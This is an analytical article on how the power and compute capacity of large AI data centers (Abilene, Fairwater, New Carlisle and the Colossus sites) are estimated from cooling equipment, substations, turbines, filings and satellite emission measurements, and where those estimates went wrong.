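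Many of the largest sites need less backup power because they train AI models. Cleanview notes that training doesn't require the same guarantee of uninterrupted power as answering users' requests. A training run that stops can continue from its last saved state, so an outage means losing some hours of work. It is not public whether Oracle and OpenAI reasoned this way at Abilene, but the amount of backup suggests they don't expect to run everything through a long grid failure.

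Some developers are building power plants as the main supply, so the rule also fails in the other direction. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas counted 59 American data centers whose developers plan to generate about 90 GW on site, more than a quarter of planned US data center capacity. Developers announced 92 percent of these projects after the start of 2025, and only about 2 GW was running by mid-2026. At such a site, an analyst who treats every generator as backup may count equipment that never carries the full load, or miss the grid connection that carries the rest.

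It is unclear whether gas is the primary or backup power source at Abilene. Oracle has called the gas plant a backup source, according to *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WTOP News. The same story quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying during a visit to Abilene that "we're burning gas to run this data center". Cleanview expects the turbines to serve as primary power at first and as backup once the grid connection is complete. The permits would allow the turbines to burn gas all year, so they don't rule out either use.

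Turbine orders are even easier to misread. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines of one model, nearly 1 GW in total, and Cleanview observed that these and the site's 180 MW of other turbines add up to about the 1.2 GW planned for Abilene. That is about 148 MW for each of the eight buildings, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. But Crusoe never said where the turbines would go, and Thomas later assigned the remaining 840 MW to Abilene "or other sites". Crusoe has since announced a separate 900 MW plant for Microsoft next door, which could use most of the order, so the match with Epoch AI's figure may well be a coincidence.

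### Reconciling the figures

The cooling equipment is the evidence that depends least on company statements. High-resolution images of Abilene show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identified as air-cooled chillers. Crusoe confirmed the type in its report and added that the chillers can cool with outside air alone in winter. Epoch AI's methodology doesn't include the cooling model's result for this site. The highest of the six estimates, 190 MW, probably didn't come from that model, because it is 129 percent of 147 MW and the model's results never exceeded 118 percent of a reference value in Epoch AI's comparisons.

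SynMax, an outside company that monitors industrial sites with satellites and drones, estimates 120 MW per building but doesn't specify whether that is total facility power or IT power. If it is total facility power, the peak PUE is only 1.17, which is low for air-cooled chillers in a Texas summer, and eight buildings would need 960 MW instead of 1.2 GW. If it is IT power, it is 17 percent above Crusoe's figure.

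The table below converts the public figures into total facility power per building. The rows are a reconstruction and may not match the six values that Epoch AI compared.

| Evidence | Calculation | Total facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| SynMax, 120 MW | taken as total facility power | 120 MW |
| Crusoe, 206 MW for two buildings | 103 MW of IT power × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Crusoe, 50,000 chips per building | 104 MW of IT power × 1.4 | 146 MW |
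| Crusoe, 1.2 GW for the campus | divided by 8 | 150 MW |
| Substations, 200 MW and 1 GW | divided by 8 | 150 MW |
| SynMax, 120 MW | taken as IT power, × 1.4 | 168 MW |
| Gas turbines, 350 MW | divided by 2, as backup for the first phase | 175 MW |

Four of the seven rows fall between 144 and 150 MW, and Epoch AI's 147 MW is in the middle of them. The higher values depend on an extra assumption, such as Crusoe having sized the turbines for two buildings with no spare capacity. Epoch AI was right to discount these values instead of averaging all six, since the midpoint of its range would have been 165 MW.

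The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the four rows are not independent. Crusoe supplied three of the figures, and it or its partners presumably sized the substations for the same plan. The agreement shows that Crusoe's numbers are consistent with each other and with the physics of the chips, but not that the buildings use that much power.

Two of the four rows also share the peak PUE of 1.4. Crusoe's 2024 report gives an average design PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, and a year later Crusoe gave 1.2 to 1.4 on an annual basis. A peak value should be higher than either average. The ratio of the announced 1.2 GW to 824 MW, the IT power of all eight buildings at 103 MW each, is 1.46. If Crusoe rounded from a figure between 1.15 and 1.25 GW, the ratio is between 1.40 and 1.52. The Microsoft campus next door will have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each on a 900 MW site, a ratio of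 1.34. So 1.4 is a reasonable default for this developer and climate, and each change of 0.05 moves the estimate by about 5 MW per building.

Headline figures also depend on the type of power counted. WTOP News reported that the ten buildings on this campus and the neighbouring one would supply 2.1 GW of "computing capacity", which is the sum of the 1.2 GW and the 900 MW. The IT power of the ten buildings is about 1.5 GW.

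The best confirmation came in September 2026, when an Oracle executive told investors on a call that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW and 75 percent of total capacity, had "been delivered to the customer". That matches 103 MW per building and 824 MW for all eight, which settles that the 206 MW was IT power and that the later buildings are no larger than the first two. However, Oracle rents the buildings from Crusoe, so it may have been quoting the same design rating.

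### The dates moved more than the megawatts

Builders started clearing land at the end of May 2024. Epoch AI now dates the buildings as follows:

| Buildings | Counted as operational from | Main evidence | IT power, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | Crusoe announced that the first phase was live; the building looked finished | 103 MW |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a building filing, consistent with images | 206 MW |
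| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | Finished exterior in March, and a post by Oracle in April | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's call with investors | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | Comparison with the progress of Building 3 | 824 MW |

Epoch AI first set several of these dates too early. In November 2025, it captioned an image from 26 September as showing the first two buildings "likely fully operational", but it now puts Building 2's date three months later. The same image shows neatly parked cars at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. SynMax considers both buildings operational from the autumn and cites an industry database that lists them as online on 31 July. SynMax's drones recorded heat from all the cooling equipment, which is good evidence that the buildings were running but doesn't show that every hall was full of chips.

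A larger correction followed in spring 2026. On 17 April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW of total facility power, with four buildings running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut the estimate to two buildings and moved the dates for the next two from 1 April to late May and for the last two from July to November. The mistake was avoidable, because the Associated Press had reported in late March that Crusoe had completed two buildings and was still working on six. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also puts the campus that month at a fifth of Amazon's 1 GW site in Indiana, or 200 MW.

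The fit-out, the months between finishing a building and having working servers inside it, misled Epoch AI. In an image from 24 March, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, with their chillers installed. The only visible sign that they weren't fully running was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Because of the delays, a November 2025 forecast that the campus would pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026 was about four months too early. Six buildings at 147 MW each need 882 MW, so the campus can only have passed 1 GW with the last pair.

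Oracle's use of "delivered" leaves some doubt about whether the chips in Buildings 5 and 6 are installed and ready. When a developer promised to deliver a building at another Stargate site in Texas, Epoch AI took the word to mean handing an empty shell to the tenant. At Abilene, Epoch AI assumes the chips are ready because Oracle owns them and was referring to its own customer. That is probably right, since a chip owner would have little to deliver besides working chips.

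The opening date for Buildings 7 and 8 is the weakest, and Oracle gave none. On 24 March, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had in September 2025. At the time, Epoch AI dated Building 3's opening to April, seven months after the September image, and reasoned that Building 8 would also need seven months. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's opening to 23 May, almost eight months after that image. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would open around 20 November, about three weeks later than the date in the database.

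The three weeks matter because the last two buildings hold a quarter of the campus's compute. Epoch AI ranks Abilene second by compute among the sites it covers, after xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. With only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e and rank fourth, just behind a Microsoft site in Atlanta with 769,000.

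## Where reading the cooling equipment failed at Microsoft's and Amazon's sites

Epoch AI identified the cooling equipment correctly at Omaha and Abilene. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another, which led to an estimate about four times its current one. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, it found no obvious cooling fans outside the buildings, so it estimated the site's size by other means.

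### The 1.5 GW mistake at Fairwater

The first Fairwater data center cools its chips with water in a closed loop. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes pipes that carry the hot water to "fins" on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, cool it before it returns. Fans that large usually belong to cooling towers, and Epoch AI used the cooling-tower version of its cooling model and got 1.5 GW, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

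The Omaha permit shows roughly how the model could arrive at 1.5 GW. Each fan at Omaha belongs to a tower cell with a nominal capacity of about 7.5 MW. At that capacity, Fairwater's 172 fans would remove 1.3 GW of heat, or 1.6 GW if capacity grows with fan area. The rough match with 1.5 GW also supports the corrected reading of Epoch AI's Omaha caption, because the uncorrected caption implies 15 MW per fan, or at least 2.6 GW at Fairwater. Epoch AI's current estimate of 369 MW is equivalent to only 2.1 MW of IT power per fan.

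A cooling tower evaporates water, but in an air-cooled condenser the fluid stays inside finned tubes and the air removes heat only by getting warmer. A condenser turns refrigerant vapour into liquid, while a dry cooler also uses air and finned tubes, but to cool water. The description in Tom's Hardware fits a dry cooler better, but the difference hardly affects the estimate because neither evaporates water.

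A kilogram of air that warms by 15°C carries away about 15 kilojoules of heat, while air that leaves a tower warm and saturated with vapour typically carries two to four times as much. By a rough calculation, a 6.1 m fan would have to move air at about 15 metres per second, the speed of a near gale, to remove 7.5 MW without evaporation, and at about 4 metres per second to remove 2.1 MW.

Air-cooled units and cooling towers can look the same from above because their large fans hide what is underneath. Some publications also call air-cooled condensers cooling towers, as Barth, Menberg and colleagues note in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*. Like Epoch AI, they use separate formulas for air-cooled units and towers, and their tower formula is based on floor area.

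Their tests also show that towers are harder to size than chillers, even when the equipment type is identified correctly. The formula overestimated total capacity by 8 percent for 36 chillers at a German research campus and by 23 percent for 596 towers in Manhattan, where the absolute errors on individual towers added up to 48 percent of the true total. It generally overestimated towers above 16 MW, and Google's Omaha towers are only just below that size. The researchers then used these results to correct their formulas, as Epoch AI did with its own reference data.

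Fan size is also becoming a less reliable clue. According to Landrette (2025), who works for a fan manufacturer, dry coolers traditionally used fans of up to 0.9 m, sometimes 30 to a unit. Designers of large data centers increasingly choose fans of 1.5 m or more, because a few large fans are quieter and use less energy than many small ones. An analyst who assumes that small fans mean chillers and large fans mean towers will make the Fairwater mistake more often.

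### How other evidence could catch the error

Epoch AI doesn't explain how it learned what the units were, but Microsoft had published enough to rule out cooling towers. Microsoft's September 2025 announcement, *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, described closed-loop liquid cooling for the whole facility. Two months later, its *Infinite scale* (2025) specified that no water evaporates from the loop in Fairwater data centers.

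Building size is a more general check, because analysts can measure a roof at any site. The table shows IT power divided by floor area. The New Carlisle row is less certain because its floor area comes from neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a copy of an article that gives 6.9 million square feet for 30 planned buildings.

| Site | IT power | Floor area | IT power per m² |
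|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | 206 MW | 91,000 m² | 2.3 kW |
| New Carlisle, first seven buildings | 398 MW | 150,000 m² | 2.7 kW |
| Fairwater, first data center, current estimate | 369 MW | 111,000 m² | 3.3 kW |
| Fairwater, first data center, if 1.5 GW were IT power | 1,500 MW | 111,000 m² | 13.5 kW |

The mistaken figure is four to six times higher than the others. That is a good reason to recheck the equipment, but it doesn't prove an error. Microsoft puts about 140 kW in each rack (cabinet), so 1.5 GW would need about 10,700 racks, which could physically fit with about 10 m² of floor each. The comparison is useful here because no comparable building comes close to that density, but it would miss an error of 30 or 50 percent. The floor area is also imprecise, because it covers three buildings, only part of which hold AI chips, and the AI racks stand on two floors.

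Documents can also support a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* mentions, as evidence for the construction schedule, that the regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of load from Microsoft in Mount Pleasant in 2026. An analyst looking for confirmation of the tower model's 1.5 GW could easily have found it here, but the MISO figure covers Microsoft's planned load in the whole village.

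### The current estimate for Fairwater

Epoch AI now estimates the site has 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100e, assuming Nvidia B200 chips. It counts the first data center as operational from 16 April 2026, the date Microsoft gave in a social media post, although the building had looked complete from above in January.

SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) gives much lower figures, 72 MW for the main hall and 42 MW for a longer hall beside it, without a source for either. Together they would support about 55,000 B200s, compared with about 177,000 for Epoch AI's 369 MW. Tom's Hardware reported that the site would house hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, which fits Epoch AI's figure better. The number of fans also supports the higher figure, since 72 MW would mean just 0.4 MW per fan, and Microsoft is unlikely to have built so much spare cooling.

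SynMax's drone images are more useful than its capacity figures. In the images from 20 August 2026, parts of the main hall's cooling array were warm and others were close to air temperature, which SynMax interprets as partial or increasing load. Epoch AI's figure may therefore be correct for the building's capacity but overstate how much was running that summer.

The longer hall gave off no strong heat signal, although Microsoft had announced that the whole facility was operational. SynMax attributes this to the hall's side-mounted cooling units, which leave no large warm surface to photograph from above.

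### A second phase that kept changing

Microsoft changed its plans for the rest of the campus while analysts were estimating its capacity. In January 2025 the company paused early work on the second phase, and a spokesperson said it was evaluating the project's scope and "recent changes in technology" (WPR, *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*). Work restarted, but in March Microsoft paused it again on a 900-acre part of the campus without giving a reason (WPR, *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again*). Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* then announced that second-phase work would begin on 1 November 2025.

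The pauses didn't delay the first data center, which was on a separate part of the campus. But an analyst who took the second phase's schedule from documents would have been wrong for most of 2025. Satellite images were the better source, because land where nobody is working looks the same from month to month.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 GW of total facility power from four buildings by late 2027. Epoch AI warned that its Fairwater figures were somewhat more speculative than its others. By May 2026, images showed that workers had regraded the land for a new design with nine more buildings. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 MW of IT power from a total of 11 buildings in May 2028, or about 2.7 GW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Fairwater is still the largest planned site in Epoch AI's November 2026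 ranking.

The design has changed again since the May images. In October 2026, Microsoft asked the village to approve seven buildings instead of nine (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*). Total floor space would grow from about 5.2 to 5.8 million square feet, and a village official expected further changes.

Epoch AI estimates that the nine buildings have a total capacity of 1,526 MW, or 3.2 kW per square metre of floor area in the earlier plan, which is close to its estimate for the first data center. At the same density, the seven larger buildings would have about 1.7 GW. The number of buildings would therefore suggest that Microsoft had cut the project by two ninths, but the floor area suggests a slight expansion.

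### A gigawatt without visible fans at New Carlisle

New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than any other site in Epoch AI's database. Amazon owns the chips there, mostly Trainium2, and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates their compute at 818,000 H100 equivalents.

Like many Amazon data centers, the site uses direct air cooling, in which fans inside the building draw in outside air, pass it over the servers and blow it out again. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, because the fans are hard to see from above. The visible finished roofs, rows of backup generators and rooftop chimneys indicate when a building is nearly ready, but not how much heat it can remove.

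Epoch AI gets the power from documents instead. Its sources include an air permit application for the northern part of the campus and the specifications of the generator model named in it. These sources suggest that Epoch AI multiplied the number of generators by their capacity and worked back to IT power. That method failed badly at Abilene, so the estimate needs a separate check.

The head of Amazon's cloud business said in an October 2025 interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI considers this a good fit for the first seven buildings, which it estimates at 398 MW and 300,000 H100e. Dividing those estimates by 500,000 chips gives about 0.8 kW per chip, including its share of the server and network, and 0.6 H100e per chip. His statement is a check on the number of chips, but it confirms the power estimate only if Epoch AI is right about how much each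 chip uses. Still, the generators and the chip count are two separate ways to reach that estimate.

The later buildings have had no such check. Epoch AI gives each of Buildings 8 to 16 the same 57 MW as the first seven, and dates them from their roofs and generators:

| Buildings | Counted as operational from | Main evidence | IT power, running total | Compute, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
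| 1–7 | 23 June 2025 | Roofs complete for over five months | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e |
| 8–11 | 23 December 2025 | Roofs complete for over seven months; generators and chimneys looked finished | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e |
| 12–16 | 23 March 2026 | Time that earlier buildings took from a similar state | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e |
| 17–18 | 19 October 2026 | Roof rule of five months, plus four for unfinished equipment | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
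| 19–32 | March 2028 (projection) | Time that Buildings 1–16 took; air permit filed in May 2026 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 H100e |

Nobody has published evidence that Buildings 17 and 18 are running. Their date comes entirely from the rule of thumb, and without them the campus would have 910 MW, less than xAI's Colossus 2. In a similar forecast in November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW of total facility power in January 2026, but Epoch AI's current dates put that in March.

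In its compute figures, Epoch AI also seems to assume Amazon's newer Trainium3 chip for Buildings 17 and 18, although it describes the site as using Trainium2 and doesn't explain the change. It counts about 750 H100e per megawatt up to Building 16 but about 1,040 for Buildings 17 and 18, the same as for Buildings 19 to 32, where it assumes Trainium3. With Trainium2, the two buildings would have about 96,000 H100e instead of 132,000.

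### Will buildings like Amazon's disappear?

Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less viable as chips use more power in less space. The limits on air cooling support this. Uptime Institute puts the practical limit for cooling units around the edge of a computer room at 20 to 25 kW per rack. *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, guidance from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends liquid loops for AI data centers with racks of 50 to 120 kW and above. Fairwater's racks, at 140 kW, use far too much power for air cooling.

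However, these limits apply per rack, and a whole building can use a lot of power without large cooling units outside, as at New Carlisle. If the floor area in the copied article is right, Amazon's buildings there have slightly more IT power per square metre than those in Abilene, which are surrounded by chillers. Amazon can apparently spread its chips over many less dense racks. According to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*, air cooling also still serves much of the world's ordinary data center capacity.

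The best evidence for Epoch AI's prediction comes from New Carlisle. In June 2026, Epoch's analysts saw unfinished cooling equipment around Buildings 17 and 18, so they pushed back their estimate of the opening date. If these are the first buildings there with Trainium3, Amazon may have needed outdoor cooling for the newer chips. Two buildings are too few to show that Amazon has abandoned the old design.

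Even if all new AI data centers have visible cooling, estimating their power from it may become harder. Liquid-cooled chips can run on warmer water, which chillers produce more efficiently. Johnson Controls, which makes chillers, claims that a design with warmer water needs 27 percent fewer of them. An analyst who counted those chillers and assumed the usual capacity for each would underestimate the site's IT power by 27 percent. Dry coolers can also replace some of the chillers, which makes it more important to tell the types of equipment apart.

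## Power equipment, exhaust and heat at the Colossus sites in Memphis

When the cooling equipment is hidden or hard to read, analysts can look at the power supply instead. All of a data center's electricity comes through a substation or from generators, and satellites can measure the exhaust from generators that burn gas. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have used all of this evidence to study two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in 2026. Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory, started on gas turbines in 2024 and has since moved most of its supply to the grid. Colossus 2 runs on gas turbines about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

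### Three substations at Colossus 1

The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations at Colossus 1 in an image from October 2025. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, had marked two of them on a Google Earth picture in July 2024. It gave capacities of 8 MW for an existing substation northeast of the building and 150 MW for a planned one to the northwest. The third, to the southeast, covers about the same area as the northwest one, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

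The utility MLGW (2025) reported in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW, and that another substation was under construction to supply the second half. Of the first 150 MW, 8 MW came through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one. These add up to exactly the amount xAI had first requested, so the 142 MW is probably the new substation's share of the agreed supply, not the limit of its equipment.

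This is a weak test of the inference, because the utility published its total five months before the date of the image, so an analyst could already have known that the site expected another 150 MW. The images were more useful for dating the work. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), the third substation looks complete on 17 September 2025 but has no connection to the building. Epoch AI first saw the red cables between them in an image from 11 February 2026. The utility had expected to deliver the power in the autumn, but the images don't show whether it did.

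### Why area is only a rough guide

A substation's rating depends mainly on how much power its transformers can pass without overheating. Adding fans and oil pumps can raise a transformer's rating by as much as two thirds without making it look much bigger from above. Utilities tend to install a spare, so a substation with three transformers may have the rating of two. The customer's contract or the line that feeds the substation can set a lower limit.

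A substation's area depends only partly on its power capacity. High-voltage parts in open air must be a minimum distance apart, and that distance grows with voltage, not with power. Extra incoming lines and space reserved for future transformers also take up ground, while indoor gas-insulated substations need only a fraction of the area. Comparing footprints worked in Memphis because the two large substations serve the same customer on the same local grid, and xAI and MLGW planned them within about a year of each other. The method would be much less reliable for comparing a substation in Tennessee with one in the UAE or China. Counting the transformers is a better guide, if the image is sharp enough and they aren't under a roof.

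The old 8 MW substation shows that a substation's area can be a poor guide to its rated capacity. MLGW planned to raise the capacity to 50 MW for $760,000, according to WREG, a Memphis television station. Data Center Dynamics reported that xAI would spend $24 million on the new 150 MW substation. The upgrade would cost about $18,000 for each added megawatt, compared with $160,000 for new construction. At that price, MLGW can hardly have planned much construction, so the rating would have grown sixfold on roughly the same plot. In May 2025 xAI was still drawing only 8 MW there, either because the upgrade hadn't happened or because xAI was leaving most of the added capacity unused. Satellite images can't distinguish between these two explanations.

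### Why 300 MW was too low for the whole site

Even a correct reading of the substations underestimates the power Colossus 1 needs. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW, mostly from Musk's disclosure of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 476 MW in total, compared with 300 MW of grid power.

Gas turbines can cover the difference. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 12 turbines still at the site, each about 16.5 MW. Together they add 198 MW, which brings the total with the grid to about 500 MW. The turbines may not run every day, however. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, xAI was expected to keep the remaining ones only as backup after the last substation was connected. If Colossus 1 draws 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, as sites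 in Epoch AI's database do on average, it needs 290 to 380 MW, and the grid alone would cover only the bottom of that range.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation's analyst considered in line with the published 300 MW. That range is too wide to be much of a check, because it includes the grid supply, the IT power and the total facility power, which span more than 170 MW.

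One reason for the wide range is that xAI was replacing the cooling equipment while analysts were counting it. The site had both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers in 2025, and by February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers. In September 2025, when some chillers were already gone and the third substation was not yet connected, Epoch AI cut its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 MW. It restored the 340 MW estimate in November, based on the utility's forecast for the substation. Its compute estimate fell by a quarter and recovered within two months, although nobody had reported that xAI had moved any chips.

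### Counting turbines from the air

Gas turbines are easier to count than chillers. The Federation of American Scientists describes their cylindrical exhaust stacks, which look like circles from above, next to square grey air filters, in neat rows that all face the same way.

The best-known turbine count comes from aerial photographs of Colossus 1, taken on 31 March 2025 on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group. They showed 35 turbines. The Federation's analyst compared this with a permit for 15 and called the surplus a clear violation. However, accounts of the permit differ. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI ran up to 35 turbines, which the civil rights organisation NAACP said had no permits, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. Epoch AI also dates the turbine permit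 to July 2025, which supports this version. In that case, all 35 turbines lacked a permit in March. The image from October 2025 shows 12, which is within the limit on either account.

At Southaven, the dispute is over whether the turbines need an air permit. They sit on trailers, and xAI and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality consider them mobile equipment that can run for up to a year without one. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has long required permits for such turbines, and wrote in a January 2026 rule that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all" (quoted in Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). The NAACP sued in April, and the US Justice Department failed to get the case dismissed. On 30 October a federal judge also rejected the company's motion to dismiss,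 including its argument that the turbines count as mobile (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, 2026). The ruling confirmed that the NAACP has the right to sue (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026), and the case continues.

The dispute matters for estimating power because equipment without a permit leaves no permit to read. The plant grew quickly, and the published counts differ by a factor of more than two within half a year:

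| Date (2026) | Turbines | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| January | 27 | xAI's public figure |
| April | 33 | the groups that sued |
| after the lawsuit | 46 | the state regulator |
| mid-May | 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| July | 69 | state records |

Cleanview counted 59 turbines in the images, 13 more than the regulator had confirmed. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported the same total, based on emails between the regulator and xAI's consultants. The counts don't match exactly, because the emails place 57 turbines at Southaven and two at a site that Reuters couldn't locate. Both totals are about double what xAI had acknowledged, a discrepancy that could have been found two months earlier from one commercial satellite image.

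An analyst who relied on permits would have reached a plausible estimate of generating capacity, but only by coincidence. In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 GW. The trailers in Cleanview's images from May total about 1.3 GW, but they are different machines, and xAI had installed none of the 41 permitted turbines.

### Sizing Colossus 2 without a grid connection

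The substations near Colossus 2 don't help in estimating its capacity. In a July notice, MLGW (2025) stated that it supplied about 0.5 MW to the address under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer. Another MLGW document mentions a very large substation just west of the building and, just across the border, a gas power plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. An analyst who attributed these to the data center because they were nearby would have been wrong by hundreds of megawatts.

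Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 946 MW, using three kinds of evidence. The most exact is the S-1 filing that SpaceX had to publish before selling shares to the public. It is better evidence than a post by Musk because companies are legally liable for errors in an S-1. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips with 210 MW of "compute power", a second with 110,000 chips and 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 chips with more than 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone.

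The filing's figures add up to about 830 MW, or 946 MW when multiplied by 1.14, the IT overhead in Epoch AI's chip model. Epoch AI's two earlier figures for the site, 239 and 490 MW, also equal the filing's running totals times 1.14. The estimate is therefore based on the company's figures, and the images help establish when each cluster was ready.

Epoch AI then checked the result against the equipment. The cooling units would support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, which are 10 percent and 5 percent below the 946 MW estimate for IT power. The match looks closer in Epoch AI's entry because it mentions these figures next to the 830 MW for servers alone. A 10 percent gap is still good agreement for a cooling model that can be off by a factor of two, at a site that mixes chillers with large dry coolers.

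Published chip counts vary much more. Cleanview gives roughly 550,000. A figure of 770,000 also circulates, together with a computing power of nearly 1 GW, but those two numbers can't both be right. They leave 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, and a B300 can draw more than that by itself. The 440,000 chips in the filing fit the power much better.

Turbine capacity now overstates the site's IT power. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reported that the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW by July 2026. Divided by a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support almost 1,270 MW of IT power, a third more than Epoch AI's estimate. Some excess is normal, because a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, and gas turbines produce less power in hot weather. xAI was also building ahead of demand.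 Epoch AI expects a third building to bring IT power to 1,531 MW in February 2027, although the cooling it expects would remove only about 1,390 MW of heat unless xAI adds mobile coolers.

### Measuring the exhaust from orbit

A turbine count doesn't show how heavily the turbines are running, but their exhaust depends on the fuel they burn. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured the Southaven plant's emissions with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour from a geostationary satellite.

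TEMPO detects nitrogen dioxide by the sunlight the gas absorbs. Its pixels measure 2 by 4.5 km, about 9 km², while the power plant's site covers less than half a square kilometre. The pixels are too large to resolve the plant, so the instrument detects only the cloud of gas that drifts away from it.

The researchers found that average concentrations within 10 km of the plant were 50 percent higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, before the plant started. The highest values moved from the Memphis urban area, northeast of the plant, to the pixel immediately north of the plant. Slightly weaker winds could not explain the change. The nearby TVA gas plant could not explain it either, because its monitors recorded steady emissions of about 20 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour.

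To get from concentrations to an emission rate, they worked through five steps for each two-week period between August 2025 and August 2026:

1. They rotated every cloud-free image so that the wind blew in the same direction, then averaged the images. The plume adds up this way, while random noise cancels out. They discarded hours with winds below 3 metres per second.
2. They subtracted a background image from before the turbines arrived, adjusted for the season, to remove the city's own pollution.
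3. They measured the nitrogen dioxide in slices across the plume and multiplied it by the wind speed. Kilograms per metre times metres per second gives kilograms per second.
4. They multiplied by 1.38 to include nitric oxide, the other nitrogen oxide in the exhaust, which TEMPO doesn't measure. They kept only the top fifth of the values along the plume. Near the plant, ozone hasn't yet turned the nitric oxide into nitrogen dioxide, and far away the gas has started to break down, so slices in both places give results that are too low.
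5. They corrected the result by a factor of 1.78. They obtained this factor by applying nearly the same method to seven power plants that have monitors in their smokestacks, where TEMPO's estimates were too low by that amount on average.

A plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg an hour. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour from March to mid-August 2026, with a peak of about 1,250 ± 235 in August. The plaintiffs calculated that the turbines could emit more than 5,000 US tons a year, equivalent to about 520 kg an hour, which is close to the December measurement.

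The ±165 is an imperfect measure of the uncertainty because most of it comes from the scatter among the 11 two-week results, and part of that scatter reflects a real rise in emissions. The correction factor is a bigger concern. It comes from remote power plants, where the air upwind could serve as the background, but Southaven is next to a large city and needed a different background calculation. Earlier studies with TEMPO found underestimates of 30 to 75 percent, depending on the method and the data version. If the factor for Southaven were 1.44, the lowest among the seven plants, the average would be about 700 kg an hour.

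Estimated emissions were about 19 times the level expected from the March 2026 permit, with a 95 percent range of 11 to 26. The lower correction factor would still put them at 15 times. The expected level, 47 kg an hour, is the sum of the limits for the 41 permanent turbines, all with equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The turbines on site were the temporary ones, and as of late July only 14 of the 69 had such equipment. The ratio therefore compares the plant that was running with its planned replacement, and doesn't show that the permitted turbines broke their limits.

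### Can exhaust be converted into megawatts?

Gauld and colleagues calculate an emission rate of 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour for the turbines without controls. They divided the 870 kg an hour by the average installed capacity of those turbines, 933.5 MW, as if all of them ran at full power all the time. Dividing a measured plume by this rate to get the power generated would therefore be circular. Gauld and colleagues also note that emissions lagged behind the installation of turbines, which suggests that part of the fleet was idle. If the turbines ran at 60 percent of capacity on average, the true rate would be about 1.55 grams per kilowatt-hour.

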